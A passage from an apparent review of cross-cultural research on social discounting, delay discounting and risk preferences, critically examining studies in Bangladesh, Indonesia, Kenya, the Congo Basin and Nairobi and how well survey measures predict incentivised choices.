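Inconsistent choices were common in the villages but much rarer among the American students. Of the 39 students who gave anything, 9 switched more than once for at least one recipient. Remarks made during piloting in Bangladesh support the idea that many villagers were keeping a running total. They often talked aloud while choosing, and one had already given up five kilograms and two kilograms, so decided against giving up three.

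Tiokhin and colleagues tested whether social discounting only appears when people treat their choices as separate, by comparing the effect of distance on consistent and inconsistent givers. They found no sign of a difference in the United States or Bangladesh. The American result is useful even though it includes only nine inconsistent students, because those nine still gave less to people further down their lists. The Bangladeshi evidence is very weak. It compares 28 inconsistent givers with 7 consistent ones, and the interval for the difference in slope (−0.08 to 0.06) includes a difference nearly as large as the whole American effect. The researchers could not run the test in Indonesia.

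Participants' responses to the size of the sacrifice raise further doubts about the Indonesian data. Someone who understands the task and considers each choice separately should give more readily as the sacrifice shrinks. The odds in Tiokhin's supplement imply that a typical American student gave about 15% of the time when it meant forgoing the full amount and 94% of the time when it meant forgoing a tenth. A typical Indonesian participant gave about 32% of the time at the full amount and 52% at the next step down. At smaller sacrifices, the rate stayed between 56% and 62%, so Indonesians were hardly more willing to give up a tenth of the money than three-fifths. From the largest sacrifice to the smallest, the odds of giving rose about 88-fold for the Americans, 13-fold for the Bangladeshis and less than fourfold for the Indonesians.

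Indonesian participants would produce this pattern if they took turns or if they chose many tickets at random. The fairly high Indonesian scores do not rule out random choice, which gives an average score of 0.5. But random choice does not easily explain the effect of need. To shrink an American slope of −0.10 to −0.01, nine in ten choices would have to be random. The remaining tenth could then create a difference of at most 0.1 between needier and less needy recipients, even if participants always gave to needier recipients and never to less needy ones. The observed difference was 0.31. This reasoning holds only if participants rated need honestly and did not adjust their ratings to fit the choices they had just made.

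### Sample size and stated reasons

Samples this small can miss real effects. Using simulations, Tiokhin and colleagues estimated that their study had a 95% chance of detecting a slope as small as 0.018 in Bangladesh and 0.040 in Indonesia, in either direction. The study would almost certainly have found a slope as steep as the American one. But in Indonesia it would have detected a modest slope of −0.02, which lowers the score by 0.06 between positions 1 and 20, less than half the time. The simulations used a significance threshold of 0.05, and the article uses a stricter one of 0.004, so the chances of detection under the article's threshold were lower.

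After controlling for need and kinship, the confidence intervals exclude slopes steeper than −0.03 in Indonesia and −0.01 in Bangladesh. To detect slopes as small as those they estimated, the researchers would have needed about 4,200 participants in Indonesia and 3,200 in Bangladesh, but effects that small would have no practical importance.

The researchers also asked participants to explain their choices and sorted the answers into 13 categories. Most people at every site mentioned need, either their own or the recipient's. Most Americans also mentioned their relationship with the recipient, but only 45% of Indonesians and 15% of Bangladeshis did. Nearly all the Indonesians who mentioned relationships talked only about the importance of helping family. This is consistent with their choices, in which kinship had a larger estimated effect than at the other sites, though the estimate was uncertain.

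These explanations are weaker support than they appear. The interviewers asked Americans and Bangladeshis about each recipient but asked Indonesians only once, at the end, so Indonesians had fewer chances to mention a relationship. Most Bangladeshis had given nothing, and a person explaining why she kept some rice has less reason to talk about her friendship with the neighbour who didn't get it. The authors also sorted the answers themselves, and they almost certainly knew which site each answer came from.

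None of the checks is decisive, but together they make it unlikely that the villagers simply misunderstood the task. The effect of need is the hardest result to explain by flawed measurement, particularly because it appeared with rice and photographs in Bangladesh and with money and written cards in Indonesia. The Bangladeshi result is strong for the few people who gave but uninformative about the rest. In Indonesia, the claim that closeness has no effect of its own depends heavily on the ratings of need.

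### Herders in Kenya

Boyer, Lienard and Xu took social discounting outside the university before Tiokhin's team did. Their 2012 paper, *Cultural Differences in Investing in Others and in the Future*, compared American college students in St. Louis with city-dwellers in Hunan, China, and with Turkana, nomadic herders in Kenya who live with drought and the threat of raids. Participants chose between options such as 100 dollars for themselves or 200 for someone else, and the researchers adjusted the amounts to local purchasing power. The other person was identified by a familiar role, such as sibling, best friend or acquaintance, rather than by a position on a list.

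The recipient's identity affected how much people gave at all three sites, including among the Turkana. This is the best evidence for an effect of social distance in a population unlike those usually studied, but the degrees of freedom in the statistical tests imply only about 40 participants per site. The Turkana also gave much less overall than the other two groups, who did not differ from each other.

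The test shows that the Turkana gave more to some kinds of people than to others, but not that their giving fell steadily as closeness declined. A strong duty towards siblings would be enough to produce this result. The roles also differed between sites, because a category such as "high-school friend" would be meaningless to many herders. Tiokhin excluded the study from his review because it did not measure closeness directly. He describes the effect as weaker among the Turkana than elsewhere. The published effect sizes cannot confirm this, because the researchers appear to have used different types of test for St. Louis and the Turkana, which produce figures that are not comparable.

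Boyer and his colleagues did not hold need constant, so their result is most comparable to the slope of −0.04 in the Indonesian data when the model leaves out need and kinship. On that comparison, among the Turkana giving varied with the relationship, in West Sumatra it declined slightly with distance, and in the Bangladeshi villages it did not decline. The two studies contradict each other less than a count of positive and negative findings suggests.

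### Students in Asia and the West

Studies comparing students in different countries disagree widely about how steeply giving falls with social distance, but very little about whether it falls. Strombach and colleagues found that Chinese students gave less than German students to people close to them and more to people further away. Ito and colleagues, who asked about sharing 1,300 dollars with a group, found steeper discounting in Japan than in the United States. Romanowich and Igaki found no difference between those two countries when the amount was 150 dollars, but at 1,500 dollars the Americans shared more. Stegall's team compared their Texan students with earlier Japanese and German samples and found no significant difference in the overall amount of discounting.

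A single study can support opposite summaries. In *Cultural Similarities and Differences in Social Discounting*, Ishii and Eisen (2018) analysed hypothetical choices by 119 Japanese and 101 German students. They used a version of the hyperbola in which *N* has an exponent, *s*, so the formula becomes *v* = *V*/(1 + *kN*<sup>*s*</sup>). The Japanese students had a higher *k*, which lowers the curve from the start, and a lower *s*, which makes it flatten sooner. Stegall and colleagues cite the study as evidence that Japanese students discount more steeply, but another review, in a 2023 comparison of Chinese and French students, lists it among the studies in which Western students discounted more rapidly. Each summary reflects only one of the two differences between the curves.

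The German sample in that study also shows that the standard task can confuse people with plenty of schooling. Ishii and Eisen excluded 26 of their 127 German students because they had misunderstood the instructions and lacked at least one usable crossover point, but only 2 of 121 Japanese students for the same reason. The study therefore compares nearly all the Japanese students with about four-fifths of the Germans, and those remaining Germans may not be typical of the whole German group.

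*Cross-cultural study of kinship premium and social discounting of generosity* (Liu, Derrington and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by letting participants divide the money as they liked. 51 Chinese and 51 French students named real people at different positions on their lists, then decided how much of a sum such as 100 euros to give each of them. Because the students stated amounts directly, there was no crossover point to calculate, and their answers could not be inconsistent in the usual sense. The researchers drew one decision at random and paid out 10% of it to both people, except that money for the two most distant positions went to a charity.

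The Chinese students gave more than the French to people at the top of their lists, and their giving fell more steeply further down. But this difference was confined to relatives, and the two groups' giving to non-relatives did not differ significantly at any distance. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a larger kinship premium in China, meaning extra generosity towards relatives beyond what emotional closeness would predict. The overall curves alone would wrongly suggest that closeness mattered more to the Chinese students.

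The same position on a list may also mean different degrees of closeness in different countries. On a 100-point scale where higher numbers indicate greater distance, the Chinese students placed their neighbours at 47 on average, and the French students placed theirs at 71. For mere acquaintances, the figures were 36 and 60.

Liu's format could avoid the inconsistent choices seen in the village studies, but it would need its own adaptation. Participants typed amounts on a keyboard and saw each recipient's distance as one of 101 small icons in a row on the screen. Bangladeshi villagers had not understood even a short row of baskets running from left to right. A version in which people divide a pile of rice or coins by hand would still let them choose amounts freely, without the keyboard or the row of icons.

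### Rules about giving

The student samples suggest that giving falls with social distance in quite different countries, at least among university students. In rural populations the decline can be slight or absent, which Tiokhin and colleagues regard as evidence that neither the decline nor its hyperbolic shape is universal. They also reject broader readings of their results, such as the claim that people in Bangladesh are not generous.

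Local rules about giving could explain much of what the researchers found. In informal interviews, Bangladeshi villagers told them that people frown on giving to someone who isn't in need, because it signals that the giver feels superior. In Indonesia, people expect one another to share windfalls and surplus goods, particularly with those in need, and shame those who don't. These rules fit the low giving in Bangladesh, the high giving in Indonesia, and the importance of need in both places. Need also mattered most in economic games that other researchers ran in rural Fiji. American students may be freer to give according to how they feel about each person.

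The researchers offered this explanation after seeing the results and describe it as speculation. It also has to account for the screen and the anonymous delivery, which should have protected participants from shame and accusations of superiority. The rules could still have affected choices if people had come to believe in them, or if they doubted that their choices were secret in a village where the researchers had everyone's photograph. Poverty is another possible explanation, since people who live with scarcity may develop norms that put need first, whatever their other customs.

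Tiokhin and colleagues suggest testing the role of such rules by asking some participants to choose according to their duties towards the other person, and others according to their personal feelings. If villagers began to favour people close to them when asked to follow their feelings, the rules would be a likely reason for the flat slopes. If nothing changed, the rules could still be the reason, because a sentence in the instructions may not make someone set aside a rule she has followed all her life.

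## Do findings about delay and risk hold across countries and levels of schooling?

Delay discounting is the tendency to value a reward less the later it comes. Researchers have looked for it in far more countries than they have looked for social discounting. In *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022) analysed answers from 13,629 people in 61 countries and found delay discounting in every country.

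Their American respondents first chose between 500 dollars now, about a tenth of an average household's monthly income, and 550 dollars in 12 months. If they took the 500, the researchers raised the later sum to 600 and then 750. If they waited, it fell to 510 and then 505. People elsewhere saw amounts in local currency, scaled to local incomes. Everyone then went through a similar series with payments instead of gains, and another with sums ten times as large. All the choices were hypothetical.

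### Five anomalies

The team was more interested in five anomalies than in how much people discount. These anomalies are patterns of choice that a person with a constant discount rate would not show. Suppose a reward keeps a fraction *d* of its value for each year of delay. Someone with a constant rate chooses 550 dollars in a year over 500 dollars now if 550*d* is more than 500. If both sums move a year further away, she compares 550*d*² with 500*d*. Dividing both by *d* gives the original comparison, so she should make the same choice.

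Someone with present bias is less willing to wait when the wait starts today. She takes 500 dollars now over 550 in 12 months, but prefers 550 dollars in 24 months to 500 in 12 months, even though the extra wait is a year in both cases. A hyperbolic discount curve can produce this reversal because it falls most steeply at the start.

The magnitude effect is the tendency to be more patient with larger sums. A respondent who shows it might choose $500 now over $550 in 12 months, but would wait 12 months for $5,500 rather than take $5,000 now, although waiting adds 10% in both cases.

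In gain–loss asymmetry, people discount gains more than losses. For example, a respondent would rather receive 500 dollars now than 550 in a year, and would also rather pay 500 now than 550 in a year. In delay–speedup asymmetry, people choose differently depending on whether the same options are described as a delay or a speedup. A respondent won't wait a year for an extra 50 dollars, but she also won't give up 50 dollars to get the money a year sooner. In subadditivity, people discount more over two separate 12-month periods than over the same 24 months treated as one period.

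About 54% of respondents showed at least one anomaly. The supplement to Ruggeri and colleagues' article puts gain–loss asymmetry at 39%, delay–speedup asymmetry at 29%, the magnitude effect at 20%, present bias at 15% and subadditivity at 9%. The article itself gives 13.8% for the magnitude effect and does not explain the difference. Each anomaly appeared in every country where the team measured it.

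That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone who tossed a coin for both of the choices that define the magnitude effect would show it a quarter of the time, more often than the respondents did. The average answers are more convincing. The supplement scores each series from 0 (always waiting) to 5 (always taking the money now), and the average is lower for the large sums than for the small ones in all 61 countries. Guessing would not produce a difference in the same direction in every country. The large sums always came last, so question order could explain some of the difference, but the magnitude effect has good support here.

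The evidence on present bias is weaker. According to the article, the team tested for it using the largest later sum that a respondent had already agreed to wait for. For example, an American who turned down 550 dollars in 12 months for 500 now, but agreed to wait for 600, then chose between 500 in 12 months and 600 in 24. She had already preferred 600 in a year to 500 now, so neither answer could show present bias. By this description, only people who had refused every later sum could show it, yet the highest rates, 26%, are from Australia, Germany and Norway, where people were fairly willing to wait. The team may have scored the question in a way the article does not describe, but until that is clear, the rates are not a good basis for comparing countries.

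### Income, inequality and inflation

To measure discounting overall, the researchers combined each person's choices into a score from 0 to 19, where higher means less patient. Country averages ran from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina. The researchers called this variation modest because differences between countries accounted for no more than a fifth of the variation between people. A referee disagreed, pointing out in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* (2022) that Japan and Argentina were about two standard deviations apart. If scores followed a bell curve, the average Argentine respondent was less patient than about 96% of the Japanese respondents.

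Earlier international surveys had mostly linked low income to impatience. Ruggeri's team compared each person's income with the national median and found almost no relationship between relative income and discounting. A one-standard-deviation difference in income was associated with a difference of only 0.01 standard deviations in discounting, which could easily be chance. They concluded that low-income people are not inherently extreme decision-makers.

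The null result is narrower than that conclusion. The statistical model held savings, other assets and debt constant, so the result is only that income makes little difference among people with similar wealth. Poor people usually lack both income and wealth, and people with fewer assets did discount the future more, although this pattern did not hold among the very wealthiest. Another referee thought the conclusion premature because the study contained few analyses of individual finances.

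Discounting was slightly higher in countries with more income inequality. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when everyone in a country has the same income and rises as incomes become more unequal. A country one standard deviation more unequal had discounting scores 0.09 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.16). This is a correlation, and unequal countries differ from equal ones in many other ways.

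Inflation alone accounted for 56% of the variation in country averages, compared with 14% for inequality and 11% for GDP. Some of this probably has nothing to do with patience. If prices rise by 20% in a year, 550 dollars in 12 months will buy what 458 dollars buys today, so even a perfectly patient person should take 500 dollars now. If prices rise by 50%, the largest later sum, 750 dollars, will buy what 500 dollars buys today. Above that rate, a perfectly patient person should always take the money now and put off every payment. Argentines did tend to put off payments, with an average score of 3.6 out of 5 on that series, compared with 1.5 across all countries.

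In a country with high inflation, the score reflects people's expectations about prices as well as how they feel about waiting. The protocol uses the same proportions everywhere, but 10% more money in a year buys less than the original sum does today if prices rise by more than 10%. High inflation may also explain why most anomalies were rarer in those countries, since people who always take the money early never reverse their choices.

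### Who answered the survey

Collaborators posted links to the survey in online discussions, on forums and under news articles, and sent them to charities and other local organisations. Only respondents in Japan were paid. Everyone else needed internet access, enough interest to take part for free, and the ability to read a series of choices on a screen.

As a result, 72% of the sample had a university degree and about 1% had no more than primary education. In Pakistan, 89% of respondents had a degree, while roughly 12% of adults there have any education beyond secondary school. In Nepal the figures are 73% and 9%, and in Ethiopia 71% and 10%. In four of the five sub-Saharan countries, the share of respondents with only primary education rounds to zero. At most about 200 people in the whole sample had no more than primary education, and around 30 of them were in Switzerland.

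The exclusions may have narrowed the sample further. The researchers started with 25,877 responses and kept just over half. They removed 6,141 people for failing an attention check, which asked whether they would rather receive a tenth of a month's income now or pay the same amount in a year. Anyone who reads the question properly should take the money, but a slow reader, or someone given an awkward translation, could easily miss that the second option is a payment. A third referee asked how well the check had translated. The team also removed people who answered very quickly or left much of the survey unfinished. These exclusions are sensible ways to clean the data, but they also remove the people whose answers would show whether the survey works for weak readers.

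The low-income respondents were unusual too. In a sample made up mostly of graduates, people with low incomes are often students or early in their careers and can expect to earn more later, which puts them in a very different position from a farmer with the same income and no savings.

The survey is strong evidence that educated internet users in dozens of countries discount delayed rewards and are more patient when the sums are larger, but it provides almost no evidence about people with little schooling. The researchers controlled for education but did not report its effect, and so few respondents had little schooling that an estimate would mostly have compared secondary-school leavers with graduates.

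### Stock cubes in the Congo Basin

Anthropologists have used questions that need no reading to study delay discounting in populations the online survey could not reach. In *Future Discounting in Congo Basin Hunter-Gatherers Declines with Socio-Economic Transitions*, Salali and Migliano (2015) offered 186 adults in the Republic of Congo a choice of one stock cube today or five tomorrow. Stock cubes are a popular seasoning there, and participants received what they chose.

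Most of the participants were Mbendjele BaYaka hunter-gatherers. Of these, 53 lived in two forest camps, where they hunted and gathered most of their food, and 111 lived in a logging town, where they often worked for wages and bought food at the market. The other 22 participants were farmers from a nearby village. The regression results imply that about 81% of the forest group took the single cube, compared with 45% of the town group and 41% of the farmers. The article says the forest group discounted the future five times more than the town group, but this figure compares the odds of taking the single cube. The proportion who took it was less than twice as high in the forest group as in the town group.

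Guessing can't explain the forest result, because it would only have moved the figure closer to 50%. The town and village results are harder to interpret, because both are close enough to 50% that guessing could have produced them. It seems unlikely that nearly everyone in those two places was guessing while the people in the forest were not, but a single question can't rule it out.

The forest group turned down a fivefold return for waiting one night, while the online survey never offered more than one and a half times the money for waiting a year. Impatience that extreme would make it hard to plan anything, so other considerations probably affected the choice. Salali and Migliano suggest sharing as an explanation. People in the forest camps must share when others ask, and social rules discourage accumulating goods. If neighbours would claim four of the five cubes, a person who waited would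 end up with one cube, a day later. People who move camp often might also doubt that they or the researchers would be there the next day, though the study did not test this.

Salali and Migliano argue that patience adapts to circumstances and increases when people can store and keep what they have. Another possible explanation is that patient people are more likely to move to town. Among the hunter-gatherers, those who often worked for wages were more willing to wait, which fits both explanations. Salali and Migliano propose following people as they move from the forest to the town, because their data come from a single point in time. The study did not compare people by schooling.

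They cite two earlier studies with similar results. Tucker found that Mikea forager-farmers in Madagascar chose immediate and low-risk options more often than their farming and fishing neighbours. Godoy and colleagues found that the Tsimane were less patient on average than two American samples. Foragers have therefore made impatient choices with more than one kind of reward, but each study compared groups that differed in much more than how they got their food.

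### Price lists for risk

Risk researchers face a similar problem, and their best-known tool is much more demanding than a choice between stock cubes. The Holt–Laury task is a price list in which the probabilities change instead of the amounts. In the original version, option A pays either $2.00 or $1.60, and option B pays either $3.85 or $0.10. Both options have a 10% chance of paying the higher amount in the first row, and that chance rises by 10 percentage points per row until it reaches 100% in the tenth.

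With four chances in ten of the higher prize, A is worth 1.76 dollars on average and B is worth 1.60. With five in ten, A is worth 1.80 and B is worth 1.98. A person who cared only about the average would choose A four times and then switch to B. Someone who dislikes risk switches later, and the number of times she chooses A measures her risk aversion. In the last row, B pays 3.85 dollars for certain and A pays 2.00, so anyone who still chooses A has probably misunderstood.

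In a task with ten choices between two gambles, a respondent has to compare four amounts each time and understand what a chance such as three in ten means. Other tasks are much simpler. In the Gneezy–Potters task, the researcher gives the respondent some money and she decides how much of it to bet. If she wins a coin toss, she gets back, for example, two and a half times her bet; otherwise she loses it. In the Eckel–Grossman task, she picks one gamble from a short series in which each gamble has a larger possible win and a worse worst outcome than the one before.

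Charness and Viceisza (2016), in *Three Risk-elicitation Methods in the Field*, compared three methods among villagers in Senegal: the Holt–Laury task, a version of the Gneezy–Potters task, and a self-rating of willingness to take risks. An earlier version of the paper, *Comprehension and Risk Elicitation in the Field*, reported that few participants understood the Holt–Laury task well. In the self-ratings, women described themselves as more willing to take risks than the tasks with real money suggested, and Charness and Viceisza doubted that the pattern of answers was accurate. *Measuring Risk Attitudes in the Field* lists self-ratings as the least complex way to measure risk preferences, but a short question can still be hard to answer meaningfully, as the problems with agree-disagree scales showed.

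Inconsistent choices are common in other rural and low-income samples. When Jacobson and Petrie gave adults in Rwanda a series of choices between gambles, more than half made at least one inconsistent choice. Numeracy also affects which task works best. Dave, Eckel, Johnson and Rojas compared the Holt–Laury and Eckel–Grossman tasks in *Eliciting risk preferences* (2010) and found that the Holt–Laury answers were noisier. For people with weak number skills, the simpler Eckel–Grossman task was less noisy and predicted choices about as well. For people with strong number skills, the Holt–Laury task predicted choices well enough to make up for its extra noise.

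This supports using simple tasks with people who have little schooling, though these tasks are less precise. One bet or one choice of gamble usually places a person only within a broad range of risk preferences. Charness, Gneezy and Imas (2013) explain that researchers typically choose complex methods when they want to estimate the parameters of a particular model of decision-making.

Simple tasks also make confusion harder to see. The Holt–Laury task has ten questions with two options each, so there are 1,024 ways to answer it. Only 11 of these involve no switch or a single switch from A to B, so someone who answered at random would look consistent about 1% of the time. In the Gneezy–Potters task, a person makes only one bet, and no bet is inconsistent. A villager who misunderstands the coin toss and bets half her money looks the same as one who understands it and is moderately cautious.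 Researchers therefore need to check comprehension separately, because fewer visible errors in the simpler task do not prove that people understood it better.

### Impatience, caution and noise

If people with little schooling only gave noisier answers, whether they looked more impatient or cautious would depend on the task. In the online survey's series of small gains, where higher scores mean more impatience, a person guessing would score 2.5 out of 5 on average. The Ethiopian respondents averaged 4.6, so adding people who guess to that sample would make Ethiopians look more patient. The Danish average was 2.6, and guessing would hardly change it. Noise therefore can't explain the high scores in poorer countries, or the choices in the Congolese forest camps. Inflation, lack of savings and rules about sharing are more plausible explanations, and each can make taking the money now sensible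 even for someone who doesn't mind waiting.

Findings about risk are harder to compare. A person guessing in the Holt–Laury task chooses the safer option five times on average, once more than someone who cares only about average winnings. In the Gneezy–Potters task with the coin toss described above, a person guessing would bet about half their money on average, while someone who cares only about average winnings would bet all of it. Guessing therefore looks like caution in both tasks, but it makes a very cautious population look less cautious than it is. If two groups have the same attitudes to risk but differ in numeracy, the less numerate group could appear either more or less cautious.

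The size of the stakes also makes comparisons difficult. In Binswanger's experiments in India, villagers tended to become more risk-averse as the stakes rose. A sum that a student barely notices may be several days' wages for a farmer, so the farmer may turn down a gamble that he would accept if the sum mattered as little to him as it does to the student. Scaling the stakes to local wages reduces this problem, but a bad outcome may still hurt a person with no savings more than someone who earns the same wage and has savings.

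## Do self-ratings and hypothetical choices predict behaviour equally well everywhere?

Incentivised choices are expensive and usually take too long for a large survey, so economists have looked for unpaid questions that predict what people do when money is at stake. The largest attempt is the Global Preference Survey, which Falk, Becker and colleagues (2016) describe in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*. In 2012 the polling company Gallup put its 12 questions to about 80,000 people in 76 countries. Gallup drew representative samples and conducted most of the interviews face to face, so the survey could reach people whom an online questionnaire would miss.

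The questions cover patience, risk-taking, altruism, trust, returning favours and punishing unfair treatment. The survey measures trust and punishment with self-ratings alone, and the other four with both a self-rating and a hypothetical choice. For altruism, people rate from 0 to 10 how willing they are to give to good causes without expecting anything in return, and say how much they would donate if they unexpectedly received 1,000 euros. The researchers converted such sums into local currency and scaled them to each country's median household income.

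### Five questions instead of 31

The survey had to fit into seven or eight minutes, which left no time for long price lists. For patience and risk, it uses a staircase, a series of five choices in which each answer determines the next question. In the risk version, each choice is between a sure payment and a draw with an equal chance of 300 euros or nothing, worth 150 euros on average.

Suppose a respondent values the draw at 105 euros. The interviewer first offers her 160 euros for sure, and she takes it. The interviewer then lowers the offer to 80, and she chooses the draw. When the offer rises to 120, she takes the money. She then chooses the draw over 100 euros but takes 110. Her crossover point lies between 100 and 110 euros, which gives her a score of 11 on a scale from 1 (most cautious) to 32. These five questions place her as precisely as a price list with 31 rows would.

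The staircase saves time by never asking a question whose answer could contradict an earlier one, so it cannot identify inconsistent respondents. If the same woman chooses the draw at 160 by mistake, the interviewer offers her 240, then 200, 180 and 170. She correctly takes the money every time, and the survey records a crossover point of about 165. Errors are visible only at the top of the scale, where a few respondents choose between the draw and a sure payment of 300 euros or more. Someone who picks the draw there has misunderstood, but only one in 16 respondents who guess would reach that question and pick the draw.

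A person who guesses throughout is equally likely to get any of the 32 scores. Her average crossover point is 160 euros, slightly more than the draw is worth on average, so she looks indifferent to risk, whereas guessing in the Holt–Laury and Gneezy–Potters tasks looks like caution.

### Choosing the questions in Bonn

Falk, Becker and colleagues (2016) explain in *The Preference Survey Module* how they chose the questions. They brought 409 University of Bonn students who had never taken part in an experiment to the laboratory twice, a week apart. The students made incentivised choices about risk in one session, for example, and answered survey questions about risk in the other, so they could not just repeat an answer from a few minutes earlier.

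The researchers tested 199 survey questions, roughly 30 for each preference, and looked for the combination that best predicted the incentivised choices. Two questions per preference were enough. The researchers later replaced the longest questions with simpler versions, including the staircases, so that interviewers could use the survey by telephone and with people who had little schooling.

For risk, the students completed two price lists with 21 choices each, and the researchers averaged the results. Eighty-six of the 409 students switched more than once in at least one of the lists, so some students at a German university also had trouble with price lists.

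Both kinds of question worked about equally well for risk. The correlation with the incentivised choices was 0.34 for the staircase and 0.35 for the self-rating. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means that both measures rank people in the same order. These values look low partly because the experiments are noisy. When 44 people repeated the risk experiment after a week, their first and second results agreed only moderately. Falk and colleagues report this agreement as 0.35, but describe it both as a correlation and as the share of variance explained. If it is the share of variance, the correlation is 0.59. With either value, the noise in the experiment would keep any survey question's correlation with it from coming close to 1.

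The team then tested the survey in 22 countries, including Kenya, with 10 to 15 people in each. Some Muslim respondents objected to the word "lottery" because Islam forbids gambling, so the researchers changed it to "draw". People in countries with high inflation said their answers about waiting would depend on prices, so interviewers now ask everyone to assume that prices will stay the same. Otherwise, Falk and colleagues judged that people understood the questions very well. But they tested this by asking people to explain the questions in their own words, which cannot show whether people's answers predict their behaviour.

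### The same test in Nairobi

Bauer, Chytilová and Miguel (2020), in *Using Survey Questions to Measure Preferences*, repeated the validation with 123 residents of Kibera, a poor neighbourhood of Nairobi. Participants earned about three dollars a day on average. More than half were unemployed, and about 30% had never attended secondary school. They too visited a laboratory twice, a week apart, answering the survey on one visit and making incentivised choices on the other, in random order.

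Participants earned about two and a half days' income on average from their choices, so the stakes were high. In the risk task, they chose between a lottery that paid either 2,000 shillings (about 20 dollars) or nothing and a sure payment that rose from 0 to 2,000 shillings from one choice to the next. In the time task, they chose between 600 shillings today and a sum in three months that rose from 600 to 1,320 shillings. In the altruism task, they decided how much of 1,000 shillings to give to a charity.

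The table compares the correlations in the two cities, with 95% confidence intervals for Nairobi. A positive correlation means that people whose survey answers showed a stronger preference also tended to show it more strongly in their incentivised choices.

| | Hypothetical choice, Nairobi | Hypothetical choice, Bonn | Self-rating, Nairobi | Self-rating, Bonn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patience | 0.40 (0.24 to 0.54) | 0.55 | −0.06 (−0.23 to 0.12) | 0.41 |
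| Risk-taking | 0.25 (0.07 to 0.41) | 0.34 | −0.02 (−0.20 to 0.16) | 0.35 |
| Altruism | 0.41 (0.26 to 0.55) | 0.39 | 0.07 (−0.11 to 0.24) | 0.38 |
| Returning favours | 0.29 (0.12 to 0.45) | 0.35 | 0.06 (−0.12 to 0.23) | 0.30 |

In Nairobi, the hypothetical choices kept most of their predictive power, while the self-ratings lost nearly all of theirs. Bauer and colleagues tested 16 correlations between self-ratings and choices, including some for questions they had added. None was above 0.15, and seven had the wrong sign.

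Participants also showed no sign of exaggerating their generosity when the money was hypothetical. In the Bauer and colleagues working paper, they said they would donate, on average, about 20% of an imaginary windfall of 3,200 shillings, and they gave away about 20% of a real 1,000 shillings.

### Limits of the hypothetical choices

A hypothetical question can match real behaviour on average without predicting what each person will do. Participants could also pay 20 shillings to take 500 away from a stranger. About 20% did so with real money and 17% in a hypothetical version, but the correlation between the two choices was only 0.05. These figures imply that about five people chose to harm the stranger both times, when chance alone would have produced about four. A survey with only the hypothetical question would have estimated the rate of spite about right but mostly identified the wrong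 people.

The results for patience and risk are also less secure than they look in the table. Because participants might have remembered their earlier answers, Bauer and colleagues tested whether they could recall ten letters a week after seeing them. Among people with good memories, hypothetical patience strongly predicted real patience, with a regression coefficient of 0.55. Among the rest, the coefficient was 0.15, which could be due to chance. Participants would have struggled to copy their answers directly because the sums and delays differed between the two sessions, but they could easily have remembered always taking the money today. The difference could also arise because people who remember letters well answer more carefully.

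The risk staircase had a coefficient of 0.32 among people who answered the survey first and 0.12 among those who started with the incentivised choices. Each group had only about 60 people, so the gap may be due to chance, but the evidence that the risk staircase predicts behaviour in Nairobi is still modest.

The hypothetical choices also resemble the experiments, so the same misunderstanding can affect both. A participant who thinks the researchers have rigged the draw will refuse it in both sessions, and her answers will agree even though they have little to do with her attitude to risk. Such a misunderstanding cannot raise the correlation between self-ratings and the experiments. The Nairobi results are therefore good evidence that researchers can often replace real money with imaginary money, but weaker evidence that either task measures attitudes to risk (construct validity).

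### What a useless item does to a combined score

The main results of the Global Preference Survey combine the self-rating and the hypothetical choice into one measure. Falk and colleagues convert both to a common scale and take a weighted sum. They use the same weights, which come from the Bonn experiments, in all 76 countries. For risk, the hypothetical choice has a weight of 0.47 and the self-rating 0.53.

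If the two items have correlations *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> with behaviour, weights *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub>, and a correlation *c* with each other, the combined score's correlation with behaviour is

*r* = (*w*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*r*<sub>2</sub>) / √(*w*<sub>1</sub>² + *w*<sub>2</sub>² + 2*w*<sub>1</sub>*w*<sub>2</sub>*c*)

If the items are uncorrelated, *c* is zero. With the Nairobi figures for risk, the top of the fraction is then 0.47 × 0.25 − 0.53 × 0.02, or 0.107, and the bottom is √(0.47² + 0.53²), or 0.708. The combined score therefore has a correlation of 0.15 with behaviour, compared with 0.25 for the staircase alone. If the items were moderately correlated, with *c* at 0.3, the result would be 0.13.

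Adding the self-rating makes the measure worse because the self-rating gets more than half the weight but provides almost no information about the choices. To detect the same relationship, a researcher would need nearly three times as many respondents with the combined score as with the staircase alone. In Bonn the same formula gives 0.49 if the items are uncorrelated and 0.43 if *c* is 0.3. Both are better than either item alone, so the combination made sense for the students it was designed for.

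A bad self-rating does less damage to the patience measure, because the self-rating has a weight of only 0.29. The same calculation gives 0.35 for the combined score and 0.40 for the staircase. For altruism, where the self-rating's weight is 0.46, the figures are 0.36 and 0.41. Of these three preferences, risk is therefore the one for which a bad self-rating does the most damage.

This could affect comparisons between countries. Falk and colleagues report that the ten most risk-tolerant countries in their data are all in the Middle East or Africa. If self-ratings elsewhere in those regions are as uninformative as in Kibera, more than half of each person's score comes from a question that barely predicts how they choose between gambles. Kibera residents rated their willingness to take risks at 6.9 out of 10 on average, but in the staircase they valued a draw worth 450 shillings at only about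 340. These answers are compatible because a 7 has no fixed meaning, but ranking populations by self-ratings could easily produce a different order from ranking them by choices.

The global data contain another hint of this problem. Across countries, average patience and average risk-taking correlate at 0.19 when measured with the staircases and at 0.55 when measured with self-ratings. This may be because people in some countries choose higher numbers whatever the question, which would fit the trouble with agree-disagree scales in Sierra Leone and elsewhere. But patience and risk-taking may actually be related in everyday life in a way that choices about money do not capture.

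### Why did the self-ratings fail?

The most obvious possible explanation is abstract wording. In the pilot for the Nairobi study, participants had difficulty with the word "risks", although the earlier international pilot had included Kenya and reported few problems. Bauer and colleagues added an example about starting a business without knowing whether it will succeed. This may have clarified the question, but it may also have made people consider whether they would like to own a business. The example can't be the whole explanation, because the patience question, which had no added example, also failed. It refers to giving up "something that is beneficial for you today", without specifying what or for how long. A respondent might think of school fees or of skipping a meal, while the experiment involved 600 shillings and a three-month wait.

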